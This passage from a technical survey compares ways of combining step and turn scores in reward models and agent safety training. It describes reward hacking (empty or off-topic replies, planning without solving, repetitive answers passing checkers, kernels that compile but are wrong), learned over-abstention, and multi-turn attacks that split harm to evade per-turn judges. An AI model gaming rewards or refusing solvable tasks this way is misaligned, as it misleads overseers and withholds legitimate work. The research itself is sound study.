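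A separate comparison gives better evidence. People had checked the solutions for errors, but the scorer was trained only on whether each solution contained one. The best temperature was 0.2. At that setting, the scorer beat those that combined step scores in other ways, including a plain average, and came close to one trained on labels for every step. In a third experiment, on questions from 14 subjects such as law and chemistry, the best temperature was 0.03. A developer would therefore have to tune the temperature for each kind of data, and would need at least some step labels to do it well.

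On 500 mathematics problems, with three answering models and between 8 and 64 answers per problem, the scorer selected a correct answer 55.2% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for the next-best scorer and 50.2% for majority voting. The scorer was trained with a softened maximum of error probabilities, but Jia and colleagues ranked answers by the product of its step scores. They used the minimum for some of the competing scorers, so the differences in accuracy could come from the scorers, the way their step scores were combined, or both.

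Safety data often have the same structure. A reviewer may know that a trajectory ended in a data leak without knowing which turn caused it, and a leak, like an error in a proof, can't be undone later. The method might therefore learn turn scores from incident reports, though no one has tested this. Encouragingly, when Jia and colleagues replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct", the ProcessBench result fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. The equivalent in safety data would be harmful trajectories that reviewers had passed as harmless.

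Self-correction is harder to transfer to agents. When a model notices a mistake and starts again, a correct solution can contain a wrong step, so scoring it by its worst step underrates it. Jia and colleagues propose removing withdrawn steps and judging only the reasoning that still stands. This would also suit an agent that repairs a clumsy search query, but it would be wrong for one that sends a confidential file and then apologises, because the file has still left the company.

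### What ranking can reveal about training

Best-of-N experiments test whether an aggregation of step scores ranks good answers above bad ones among those a model already produces. This is useful to check before training, because an aggregation that often ranks wrong answers first would also reward them. The experiments give little reason to expect this problem with the average, the minimum or the product, at least for mathematics solutions of a few to a few dozen steps.

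Ranking experiments can't show how a model would change if it were trained on the scores. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an answer that gets a high score it doesn't deserve. With 128 answers per question, such an answer appears about once in 8,000 questions, so it has almost no effect on measured accuracy. Training can make these answers common, because it reinforces whatever gets a high return. For the same reason, it can teach a model to pad its trajectories with harmless turns or to stop early. The models in a ranking experiment aren't rewarded for doing either, so an aggregation's weakness to these behaviours affects its results only to the extent that the answers already differ in length. The average's small lead in the comparison by Zhang, Gao and colleagues therefore doesn't mean that an average is safe to train on.

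Measuring only the final result also hides faults in how the model reached it. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models*, a scorer trained on labels derived from completions selected slightly more correct answers than one trained on human labels, 65.9% against 64.9%. But it was much worse at locating errors, scoring 40.1 on ProcessBench against 56.5. For solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, a scorer trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels, which also come from completions, found the error in 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the scorer trained on human labels.

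An agent can complete its task but leak a password on the way. An experiment that measures only task success would count that trajectory as a good choice. To compare the safety of different ways to aggregate step scores, an experimenter would have to label the trajectories for harm and measure how often the top-ranked one contains an unsafe turn.

Scorers that rank about equally well can also behave differently as training rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a scorer without labels, and in best-of-8 selection it was competitive with scorers trained on human step labels. They also used it as a reward in training, where a model can raise its measured reward without reasoning better, which is called *reward hacking*. Their scorer led to this less often and less severely than a scorer trained on the same solutions with their correct labels. Finding the best aggregation for training therefore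 requires training runs, such as those of Cheng and colleagues, whose method PURE took the minimum from ranking and used it in training.

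## Training experiments on reasoning and tool use

Process reward models had worked well for ranking answers, but developers had much less success training on their scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in how step scores are combined, since ranking experiments commonly use a solution's lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning adds up all of them. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well, and they compared it with the usual sum.

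### How PURE assigns credit

Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps. PURE gives step $t$ the return

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, because the earlier steps led the model there. Later steps can't change the minimum, so they get 0. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by its soft-minimum weight, as defined at the start, and then, for each step, adds up the weighted scores from that step onwards. As the temperature approaches zero, this becomes the rule above. The rest of the training code still adds up rewards, so it stays the same.

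Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model's answer, taken from a training run, to a problem about rotating a complex number. Three of the answer's nine steps plan the solution and six carry it out, with mistakes. Their scorer gives correct steps positive scores and wrong steps negative ones. The table shows each step's credit before the algorithm subtracts a baseline. The soft minimum uses a temperature of 1, and the last column applies the exact rule.

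| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, soft minimum | Credit, exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.70 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.70 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | 0 |
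| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0 |

The sum gives the planning steps a lot of credit even though the answer is wrong, because their high scores outweigh the later mistakes. The update makes planning more likely and solving less likely. The soft minimum makes all nine steps less likely and pushes hardest against the fifth, where the first mistake occurs. The exact minimum penalises the first seven steps equally, so it doesn't single out that mistake.

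Steps after the worst one get a 0, but they can end up above or below zero because PURE subtracts the same baseline from every token of an answer. If the other attempts at a problem score well, the baseline is positive, and correct steps after the worst one end up slightly below zero. Steps that follow a mistake end up slightly above zero if the other attempts score badly. Both effects are small because PURE computes the baseline by dividing by the maximum length of 8,192 tokens instead of the actual length.

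### The minimum against the sum

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on the human labels in PRM800K to produce step scores. They then trained three language models on about 8,000 competition problems, with eight answers per problem in each round. One version of the training used only the step scores, another used only a check of the final answer, and a third used step scores on every problem plus answer checks on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks.

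| Model | Before training | Step scores, minimum | Answer checks | Step scores plus checks for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training collapsed at step 25 when the sum replaced the minimum. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% the model scored before training. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. On one benchmark, it matched the accuracy of training on answer checks in about 30% as many steps.

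The table gives one average as 49.3, but the five benchmark scores behind it average 48.3, the same as for answer checks alone. The combined version's lead, at 53.3, comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems on which it scored 82.5% and the other two versions scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three versions average between 45.3% and 46.0%. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, so the table doesn't show what happened when training later went wrong. Still, the collapse under the sum is much larger than any of these differences.

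They also tested how strict the minimum should be. On Qwen2.5-7B with some answer checks, average accuracy was 45.6% at a temperature of 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. The five scores listed for 0.1 are identical to those of the run that used only step scores, which suggests a copying error. If the scores for 0.1 are correct, they favour a softened minimum over a nearly strict one.

### Three ways to exploit the scores

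Scoring by the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained only on step scores, hacking began at about training step 270. The combined step score kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that used only step scores, and they describe three forms of it with different causes.

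In the first, the model plans but never solves the problem. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it listed seven steps with headings and named useful identities, but never substituted any numbers. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to summing the step scores, which gives planning steps positive credit even in wrong answers. Taking the minimum removes that credit, but a model that expects to make a mistake can still raise its return by leaving out the solution. In the rotation example, the three planning steps alone would have a minimum of 0.75, whereas the full answer has a minimum of −0.70.

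The second form comes from an early version of the baseline, which was biased against extra steps, as described earlier. The scorer treated a blank line as the start of a new step, so the model stopped writing blank lines and put its whole answer into one step. In one such answer, it gave the length of a line in a triangle as √545 instead of 30. Changing the baseline fixed this without any change to the aggregation.

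The third form, which ended the scorer-only runs, consists of empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." Cheng and colleagues attribute these to the scorer, which reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows. It therefore gives a high score to a harmless sentence even when that sentence is the entire answer. Taking the minimum probably contributes too, since it favours stopping early. Under a sum, a correct nine-step solution would score far higher than a polite sentence. Checking the final answer for a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable in the main experiments.

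Those checks can fail as well. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores relative to the answer checks. At step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Treating repetitive answers as wrong hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words. Using the minimum step score doesn't prevent this, because a repeated step lowers the minimum only if the scorer gives it a low score, and this scorer didn't.

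### Would an average have collapsed too?

Cheng and colleagues compared the minimum with the sum, but not with the average. The sum could have caused the collapse either because good steps can offset bad ones or because the return grows with the number of steps. They argue that this growth destabilises training, and that the minimum helps partly by keeping returns within the range of a single score. An average also does this, so it might have avoided some of the instability.

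Averaging would still let good steps offset bad ones. In the rotation example, dividing the sum's credits by nine leaves every sign the same, so the planning steps still gain. If all nine steps instead shared one advantage, they would all become less likely whenever the other attempts averaged more than the full answer's 0.28. PURE changed both the aggregation and the distribution of credit, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

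Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, object instead that PURE is conservative and that such methods typically make an agent passive. This is consistent with the incentives derived earlier, but their experiments didn't include PURE, so they didn't test this claim.

### When a weak turn deserves credit

Scoring a trajectory by its worst turn is a poor fit for work that proceeds by drafts. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, which are short programs that run on graphics processors. The model writes a program, gets feedback on whether it compiles, whether its output is correct and how fast it runs, and then revises it. An incorrect program scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation.

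Baronio and colleagues first considered two simple ways to credit the turns. Giving each turn only its own score leaves a failed draft with nothing, even if it led to an excellent program. Giving every turn the best score in the trajectory ignores what each one contributed. They then tested two compromises that look ahead from each turn and discount later scores, one based on the sum and one on the maximum:

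$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_t = \max_{i \ge t}\; \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

Suppose the first draft is incorrect, the second is correct but runs at half the standard speed, and the third runs at 1.2 times the standard speed. The rules then credit the turns as follows:

| Turn | Own score | Best score | Sum, $\gamma = 0.4$ | Maximum, $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
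| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The worst-turn return of this trajectory is 0, the same as for a trajectory with three failed programs. Training on this return would push the model to get the first draft right but would not reward it for improving the program after a failure.

In tests with eight turns, the model trained on the sum with a discount of 0.4 produced the best programs, although its first drafts were weaker. The maximum with a discount of 0.8 did better when the model had fewer turns. Baronio and colleagues explain that the sum favours several good programs, while the maximum favours a single excellent one. They used the sum for their final model. On 100 new tasks, it wrote at least one correct program for 82%, compared with 56% before training. The average speed of its best programs rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times the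 standard speed. A version trained to write programs in a single turn also solved 82% of the tasks, but its best programs averaged 0.85 times the standard.

Summing the turn scores suits this task for several reasons. The number of turns is fixed in training, so the model can't raise its return by adding more. The discount is steep, so a score three turns ahead counts for 6.4% of its value. Most importantly, a failed draft does no lasting harm, because the next draft replaces it. But when an agent deletes a customer file or leaks a password, doing better on the next turn doesn't undo the harm.

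When Baronio and colleagues added partial credit to turn scores for programs that merely compiled or ran, the model learned to write programs that compiled but gave wrong results. They also had to add rules against shortcuts such as copying the reference program.

### Agents trained on an average

Zhang and colleagues, whose checklist scores in *CM2* appeared earlier, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on the average score over the turns of a conversation. The training set contained 8,000 conversations with more than 5,000 simulated tools. A language model judged the checklists and produced the tools' replies when no recorded reply was available. The table compares the agent with its starting point and with a version that only imitated the same 8,000 conversations. Higher scores are better.

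| Benchmark | Starting point | Further imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 18.6 | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn tool use | 19.4 | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 14.0 | 13.5 | 27.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 |

An average can train a capable agent without the early collapse that PURE reports with a sum. But the rule that ends a conversation after a failed required item also limits how much good turns can make up for bad ones. Training also used at most 30 turns, while τ²-Bench conversations can run to 200. The agent scored lower on that benchmark than an existing model of the same size, which scored 32.0.

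The same project tested how to distribute credit. Giving each step or turn its own advantage sped up progress at first, but training then collapsed. Using one advantage for the whole conversation was slower and more stable. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the judge's answers and the simulated tools. Averaging over many turns reduces the effect of random errors, which separate advantages would pass directly into the update. Separate advantages worked better for Wei and colleagues, but their task had only two turns.

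To train a sales agent, Yang and colleagues scored each turn for repetition, length and tone, and each complete conversation for whether the simulated customer agreed to buy and whether the agent followed the rules. The conversation scores vary much more than the turn scores, so the turn scores have almost no influence if the algorithm adds the two and then rescales the total. Yang and colleagues therefore rescaled the turn-level and conversation-level advantages separately before adding them.

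This raised the compliance score from 64.1 to 66.7 and barely changed the share of successful sales (24.1% to 24.4%). Repetition between turns fell from 15.3% with ordinary GRPO to 2.7%. Even with rescaling, sales and compliance share one conversation score, so a sale can still make up for a broken rule.

None of these experiments trains the same agent once on its minimum turn score and once on its average. Comparing PURE with *CM2* can't show which works better, because they differ in their tasks, scorers, models and credit assignment. A direct test would train two copies of one model with the same tasks and scorer, on trajectories of perhaps 100 turns. It would also need to calculate advantages the same way for both, since PURE's result may come as much from its credit assignment as from its use of the minimum.

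### Better trajectories, worse turns

Most agent training rewards only the final result, not individual turns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects individual actions in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* One of their tasks, DeepCoder-MT, gives a model up to ten turns to write a program, see which tests it fails and revise it. During training, the trajectory reward rose by 0.331, while the average score of single actions fell by 0.097.

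For the second figure, Zhu and colleagues collected 512 situations from the untrained model's attempts. At each stage of training, they had the current model take eight actions in every situation and measured how many tests the resulting programs passed. Because the situations stayed the same, the decline reflects worse actions, not harder situations. This measure differs from the average-turn return of the agent's own trajectories. No model in this comparison trained on an average of turn scores, so the result doesn't show that such training would fail.

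The researchers then compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training in identical situations, including some where they had inserted a mistake. FrozenLake is a grid where the agent has to find its way to a goal.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model acts better, ordinary situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model acts better, after a mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
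| Success rate after a mistake, untrained model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success rate after a mistake, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes and slightly worse at ordinary decisions. This is a sensible strategy when the reward depends on the final result, since a mistake doesn't lower the reward if the agent repairs it in time. Zhu and colleagues warn that the strategy is risky for financial or database operations, where some actions can't be undone. A worst-turn return would penalise a mistake even if the agent recovered from it, and an average would penalise it a little.

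The strategy also depends on having enough turns. With the full ten turns on DeepCoder-MT, the trained model solved 59.0% of the problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the untrained one. When both had only a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse, at 29.2% against 34.0%.

Zhu and colleagues improved this without scoring turns. They varied the turn limit during training and told the model how many turns remained. Results rose to 38.1% when the model had a quarter of the turns and 61.2% when it had all of them, and the quality of single actions no longer declined. A shorter limit leaves fewer turns to fix mistakes, so early decisions matter more. The method doesn't target safety, though, because a fast but harmful action also saves turns.

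Accurate turn scores also helped where they were available. On FrozenLake, a program can calculate exactly how good every move is, and training on these values kept the agent's performance steady across turn limits. On a benchmark of realistic tool use, where no such calculation exists, Zhu and colleagues found that even a strong language model couldn't score turns consistently well. This problem affects any method that combines turn scores.

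### Averaging by token or by trajectory

Besides averaging over turns and trajectories, a training algorithm has to average the update over a batch of text. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that the averaging method can reverse what an agent learns about using tools. The agents received a reward only for the final answer, so every token in a trajectory had the same advantage. Common training code gives every token in the batch equal weight, so a trajectory of 600 tokens counts three times as much as one of 200.

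Average credit for tool calls can change from positive to negative when each token, rather than each trajectory, counts equally. Suppose a correct and an incorrect attempt have the same number of turns and advantages of +1 and −1. The correct attempt has 200 tokens, 50 of them in tool calls, and the incorrect one has 600, with 120 in tool calls. If each trajectory counts equally, the average credit for tool calls is (0.25 − 0.20)/2, or +0.025. If each token counts equally, it is (50 − 120)/800, or about −0.09.

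In general, the difference between the two averages is

$$C_{\text{token}} - C_{\text{trajectory}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(L_i,\, c_i)}{\text{mean}(L_i)}$$

where $L_i$ is the length of trajectory $i$, $c_i$ is its tool-call credit per token, and Cov is their covariance. The credit falls whenever longer trajectories tend to have lower credit. In the experiments, weighting by token turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches.

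Failed tool calls make the imbalance worse. An agent usually tries again after an error, which makes the trajectory longer. If its final answer is still wrong, every successful retry also gets a negative advantage. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on math problems with a code tool, its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but a growing share of its calls failed.

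*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes a correction called TACA. When the average advantage of all tool-call tokens for a problem is negative, TACA adds a constant to each token's advantage, which raises the average to zero and preserves the differences between attempts. It also compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools, and has the model practise tool calls from earlier correct attempts. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Without the added constant, the smaller model reached 30.3%.

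These trajectories had at most six turns and no turn scores, so the study doesn't compare worst-turn and average-turn returns. The problem could still affect training on either return. When scorers are imperfect, longer trajectories tend to have a lower minimum score, so under worst-turn scoring they would receive more of the negative advantages, and weighting by token would amplify those advantages. A developer who compares aggregations should therefore check that the difference isn't caused by how the update is weighted.

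### Overlearned abstention

An agent can also learn to do nothing when that is the easiest way to earn a reward. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations in which a user reveals a problem piece by piece. Models often answer before they have all the information and then fail to recover from their first guess. To discourage this, Li and colleagues withheld part of the problem in some training conversations and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining at the end. In the others, the model received all the pieces and earned 1 for a correct final answer.

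One training experiment varied the share of unsolvable conversations for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The task score is the model's accuracy when it gets the problem in pieces, as a percentage of its accuracy when it gets the whole problem at once. The abstention score is the share of unsolvable problems on which the model abstained.

| Share of unsolvable conversations | Task score | Abstention score |
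|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Including a small share of unsolvable conversations in training improved both scores. With none, the model answered too readily. When half were unsolvable, it abstained on nearly every unsolvable problem but lost most of its ability to complete solvable ones. Li and colleagues explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving a problem, so the model starts to abstain on everything.

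If a share $m$ of conversations is unsolvable and the model answers a share $p$ of the others correctly, always abstaining earns an average reward of $m$ and always answering earns $(1-m)p$. Always abstaining is therefore better once $m$ exceeds $p/(1+p)$. Before training, the model solved about 35% of the test problems that it received in pieces, which puts the threshold at about 26%. The task score began to fall clearly when the unsolvable share was between 20% and 30%. The comparison is rough because the test problems differ from the training problems and the model's accuracy changes as it learns.

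The reward in this experiment was correct in every case, since abstaining earned nothing on a solvable problem, but the model still learned to abstain too often. A worst-turn return without a completion reward can favour refusal even on tasks the agent could complete safely, so it could encourage inaction more strongly than this reward did. A developer who trains on the worst turn should measure refusals on safe, solvable tasks throughout training, because the return can keep rising while the agent stops attempting tasks.

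## Safety training and the spread of harm over turns

*SaFeR-Steer*, by Hu and colleagues, uses the minimum in training to improve safety. In its dialogues about images, a user may approach a harmful request gradually, over up to ten turns. The experiment tests a return that includes a minimum, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from that minimum.

### How SaFeR-Steer trains a model

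Training has three stages. In the first, language models expand single questions into series of user messages. Some series are harmless, some conceal a risky aim, and some are attacks that have already succeeded against a fixed model. In the second stage, one model plays the user and another answers under safety guidelines. The filter described earlier keeps a dialogue only if every answer is safe enough and the answers are helpful enough on average. The model being trained then learns to imitate 12,934 of these dialogues. The third stage applies GRPO to 2,000 more dialogues, with five attempts at each against the Safety Tutor.

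The filter treats safety and helpfulness differently because a later answer can make up for an unhelpful one but not for a harmful one.

The training return is less strict because each turn score already mixes safety with usefulness and faithfulness. The tutor's instructions reduce this problem by also requiring the lowest usefulness mark for any answer that helps with a harmful request. With equal weights, a harmful answer that describes the image accurately would therefore score only 0.33, compared with 0.85 for a plain refusal.

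The return also differs from a single blend over the finished dialogue. Hu and colleagues calculate the blend after every turn, using the turns so far, and add up the results:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\lambda \min_{j\le t} r_j + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j\le t} r_j\Big]$$

An early failure stays in the running minimum for the rest of the dialogue, so it counts many times. Suppose a ten-turn dialogue scores 0.9 on every turn except one, which scores 0, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The failure lowers the return by 5.82 if it happens on the first turn, by 3.08 on the fifth and by 0.495 on the tenth. It would lower a plain sum by 0.9 whichever turn it happened on.

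Hu and colleagues introduced this return to penalise late failures, but as written it penalises a failure on the last turn no more than a plain sum does. If the return were only the blend for the finished dialogue, a failure would receive the same penalty at every position. The sum also favours longer dialogues, but the model has little control over length because the tutor writes the user's messages.

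### What removing the blend shows

The table compares versions of the 3-billion-parameter model on 3,227 test dialogues in five sets. It shows the percentages of dialogues that pass on safety and on helpfulness, averaged over the sets.

| Version | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.55 | 27.13 |
| Imitation and GRPO on single-turn data | 17.14 | 32.39 |
| GRPO without the imitation stage | 24.48 | 42.44 |
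| Imitation of multi-turn dialogues only | 41.61 | 57.57 |
| Full method without the tutor's adaptive attacks | 51.09 | 63.96 |
| Full method without the blended return | 51.09 | 65.91 |
| Full method | 55.54 | 70.24 |

Removing the blended return lowers safety by about 4.5 points and helpfulness by 4.3. The five safety scores for the version without it average 50.69, not the 51.09 in the table, so the safety drop may be slightly larger. Safety fell on all five test sets, by 3.1 to 7.0 points. There are enough dialogues that the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the drop, but differences between training runs could, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

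The paper doesn't state which return replaced the blend, or what value $\lambda$ had. The replacement was most likely the plain sum of turn scores, which the paper gives as its general objective. If so, the experiment compares a blend with a sum rather than the minimum alone with the average alone, and the gain could come from the minimum, the running average or the extra weight on early turns.

Other parts of the method matter more than the blend. GRPO raises safety by about 14 points over imitation alone, and roughly two-thirds of that gain remains without the blend. Training on single-turn data instead of whole dialogues lowers safety by 38 points.

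The pass rule also affects what the drop means. A judge model scores each answer for safety from −3 to 3, and a dialogue passes if its average is at least 2.8. At this length, up to ten turns, one harmful answer is enough to fail a dialogue. A ten-turn dialogue can lose at most two points in total and still pass, while even a mildly harmful answer, scored −1, loses four. A dialogue of 20 turns or more could pass with one harmful answer.

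However, a dialogue can fail without any harmful answer. The judge gives 2 to a safe refusal that lectures the user, and three of these in ten turns bring the average down to 2.7. Some of the 4.5 points may therefore reflect tone rather than harm.

### Worst turns and survival curves

Hu and colleagues also report measures that depend directly on bad turns, but only for the untrained model and the full method. These figures show that the full method works, but they don't isolate the effect of the return.

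| Measure | 3B, untrained | 3B, trained | 7B, untrained | 7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with any unsafe turn | 82.06% | 32.18% | 67.85% | 28.21% |
| Every turn passes for safety and helpfulness | 14.73% | 60.76% | 28.50% | 61.31% |
| Average of the lowest safety score (−3 to 3) | −1.23 | 1.31 | −0.62 | 1.54 |
| Final turn fails | 55.65% | 2.55% | 44.31% | 3.37% |
| Estimated survival through turn 8 | 5.98% | 67.66% | 12.91% | 71.22% |

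The trained models almost never fail on the final turn, yet nearly a third of their dialogues contain an unsafe turn. Most of their remaining failures therefore happen earlier, so a test that scored only the last answer would miss them. The models may do better on the final turn because the final request is often the most explicit, which makes it easier to recognise as harmful.

The last row comes from a *survival curve*, a tool from medical statistics that estimates what share of dialogues is still free of failures after each turn. A failure here is the first answer with a safety score below 2. The estimate through turn $t$ is

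$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of dialogues that reach turn $i$ without a failure and $d_i$ is the number that fail there. Suppose 10 of 100 dialogues fail on the third turn, 40 of the others end safely after the fourth, and 5 of the remaining 50 fail on the fifth. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, although 85 of the 100 dialogues never failed. It is lower because it assumes that the dialogues that ended early would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the rest.

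A survival curve plots $S(t)$, the probability that the lowest safety score in the first $t$ turns is at least 2. If each turn is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, $S(t)$ equals the expected worst-turn return. The curve also shows how this value changes with dialogue length, which a single average minimum does not show. For example, a constant failure rate of 4.8% per turn would produce the trained 3B model's 67.66% at turn 8, but would leave less than 1% of dialogues free of failures by turn 100. The actual rate could rise or fall in longer dialogues.

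The cutoff of 2 also counts some harmless answers as failures, because the judge gives curt refusals a 0 or 1 and gives negative scores only to harmful answers. When Hu and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 0, the trained model's estimated ten-turn survival rose from 71% to 80%, and the untrained model's from 4% to 9%. About a third of the trained model's failures were thus refusals that the judge scored low for abruptness. The tutor also penalises abrupt refusals, so the training and the test favour the same style.

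On an independent benchmark, SafeMT, the benefit shrank as dialogues grew longer. For the 3B model, training cut the share of successful attacks from 25.6% to 6.2% in two-turn dialogues, but only from 33.5% to 20.8% in eight-turn dialogues. This suggests that a model trained on up to ten turns still loses some of its protection within that range.

### Other ways to reward safe turns

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) scores safety and helpfulness separately, then adds the scores with a coefficient that sets their balance. It gives more weight to turns where the model's safety varies between attempts and where its average safety is low. These weights resemble those of a soft minimum, but they depend on how the model usually does at that turn rather than on its score in one attempt. The total is still a weighted sum over turns, so good turns can offset a bad one, and a high helpfulness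 score can offset a low safety score.

Another option is to train a separate model to intervene. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), a monitor reads the conversation and chooses a response at every turn, ranging from doing nothing to asking about the user's intentions to refusing outright. The monitor learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on whether the user's overall goal was benign or malicious, a label the monitor never sees. Including benign goals matters because a monitor trained only on malicious ones could earn full reward by always refusing.

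Hu et al. (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, aim to keep a dialogue safe at each turn, much as a controller keeps a robot inside its safe set. They train a predictor to recognise when a harmful request is emerging from the context, and use it to steer the model. The method applies the strict per-turn requirement while the model is running, so it doesn't depend on how a training return combines the turns.

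### Harm that no single turn contains

Scoring a trajectory by its worst turn catches harm only if some turn gets a low score. Suppose a hospital's agent has one table linking patient codes to names and another linking the same codes to diagnoses. Releasing either table is acceptable, but releasing both to the same person reveals each patient's diagnosis. A judge that looks at each release separately may give both 0.95, in which case the minimum and the average are also 0.95.

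No aggregation formula can distinguish a trajectory whose harm is spread over two turns from a harmless one with two ordinary requests if both receive scores of 0.95 and 0.95. An aggregation uses only the list of scores, so it must give both trajectories the same return, whatever quantile or temperature it uses.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, measured how often agents carry out harmful tasks when the user spreads them over several turns. They began with 365 harmful tasks for agents that use a file system, a web browser, a database, a note-taking program or a command line. A language model rewrote each task as a conversation with the same harmful goal. The conversations averaged 3.19 user turns and had at most seven. A judge model then read the whole trajectory and decided whether the agent had completed the task, refused it or failed. Its decisions matched human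 judgements 93.5% of the time.

All six models, current around the end of 2025, completed more harmful tasks in the multi-turn version. The increase averaged 16 percentage points and ranged from 8.8 to 27.1. Refusals fell by 6.0 to 28.1 points.

Only about 30% of the tasks split the harm into parts that look harmless separately. The other 70% keep the harmful action whole but refer to it indirectly. A judge that understood the reference could still score that action as harmful in a single turn. Agents completed the two kinds about equally often, with averages between 68% and 74% across the benchmark's categories. Splitting the harm therefore didn't make agents more likely to comply than indirect references did, although split harm is harder for a turn-by-turn judge to detect.

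Li and colleagues also tested one model on 70 tasks, inserting unrelated tasks between the original turns. The agent then completed more of the harmful tasks. Dilution is therefore worse than the arithmetic alone suggests, because harmless turns can raise the average score and also make the agent less likely to detect the harm.

### Scoring turns with their history

The simplest remedy is to show the judge everything that happened before the turn it is scoring. The first release of hospital data still gets 0.95, but the second might now get 0.05, which lowers the minimum to 0.05 and the average to 0.50. In a 100-turn trajectory whose other turns all score 0.95, the minimum would also be 0.05 but the average would be 0.94, so the choice between them matters again once a score reflects the harm. The judges in *SaFeR-Steer* and *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* both use the dialogue as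 context.

Scoring each turn with its full history takes more computation than scoring it alone. For a 100-turn trajectory, the judge has to read 5,050 turns instead of 100, unless it can reuse its earlier computation. A long history also gives the judge more to overlook.

The developer has to decide whether the judge scores the latest action in light of the history or the safety of the whole trajectory so far. If it scores the whole trajectory, every turn after an irreversible harm also gets a low score, so the average penalises an early harm more than an equally serious late one. The final score is already the lowest, so taking a minimum over the turns adds nothing.

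#### Scoring the whole trajectory once

A judge can also read the finished trajectory and give it one score, as in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. This can detect harm split between turns, and it leaves one chance for a false alarm instead of 100. But it gives less information about which action to change, and a judge reading a very long trajectory may miss a brief failure. A developer can combine the two methods by taking the lower of the whole-trajectory score and the worst turn score. The return is then low if either judge reports harm, even if the report is a false alarm.

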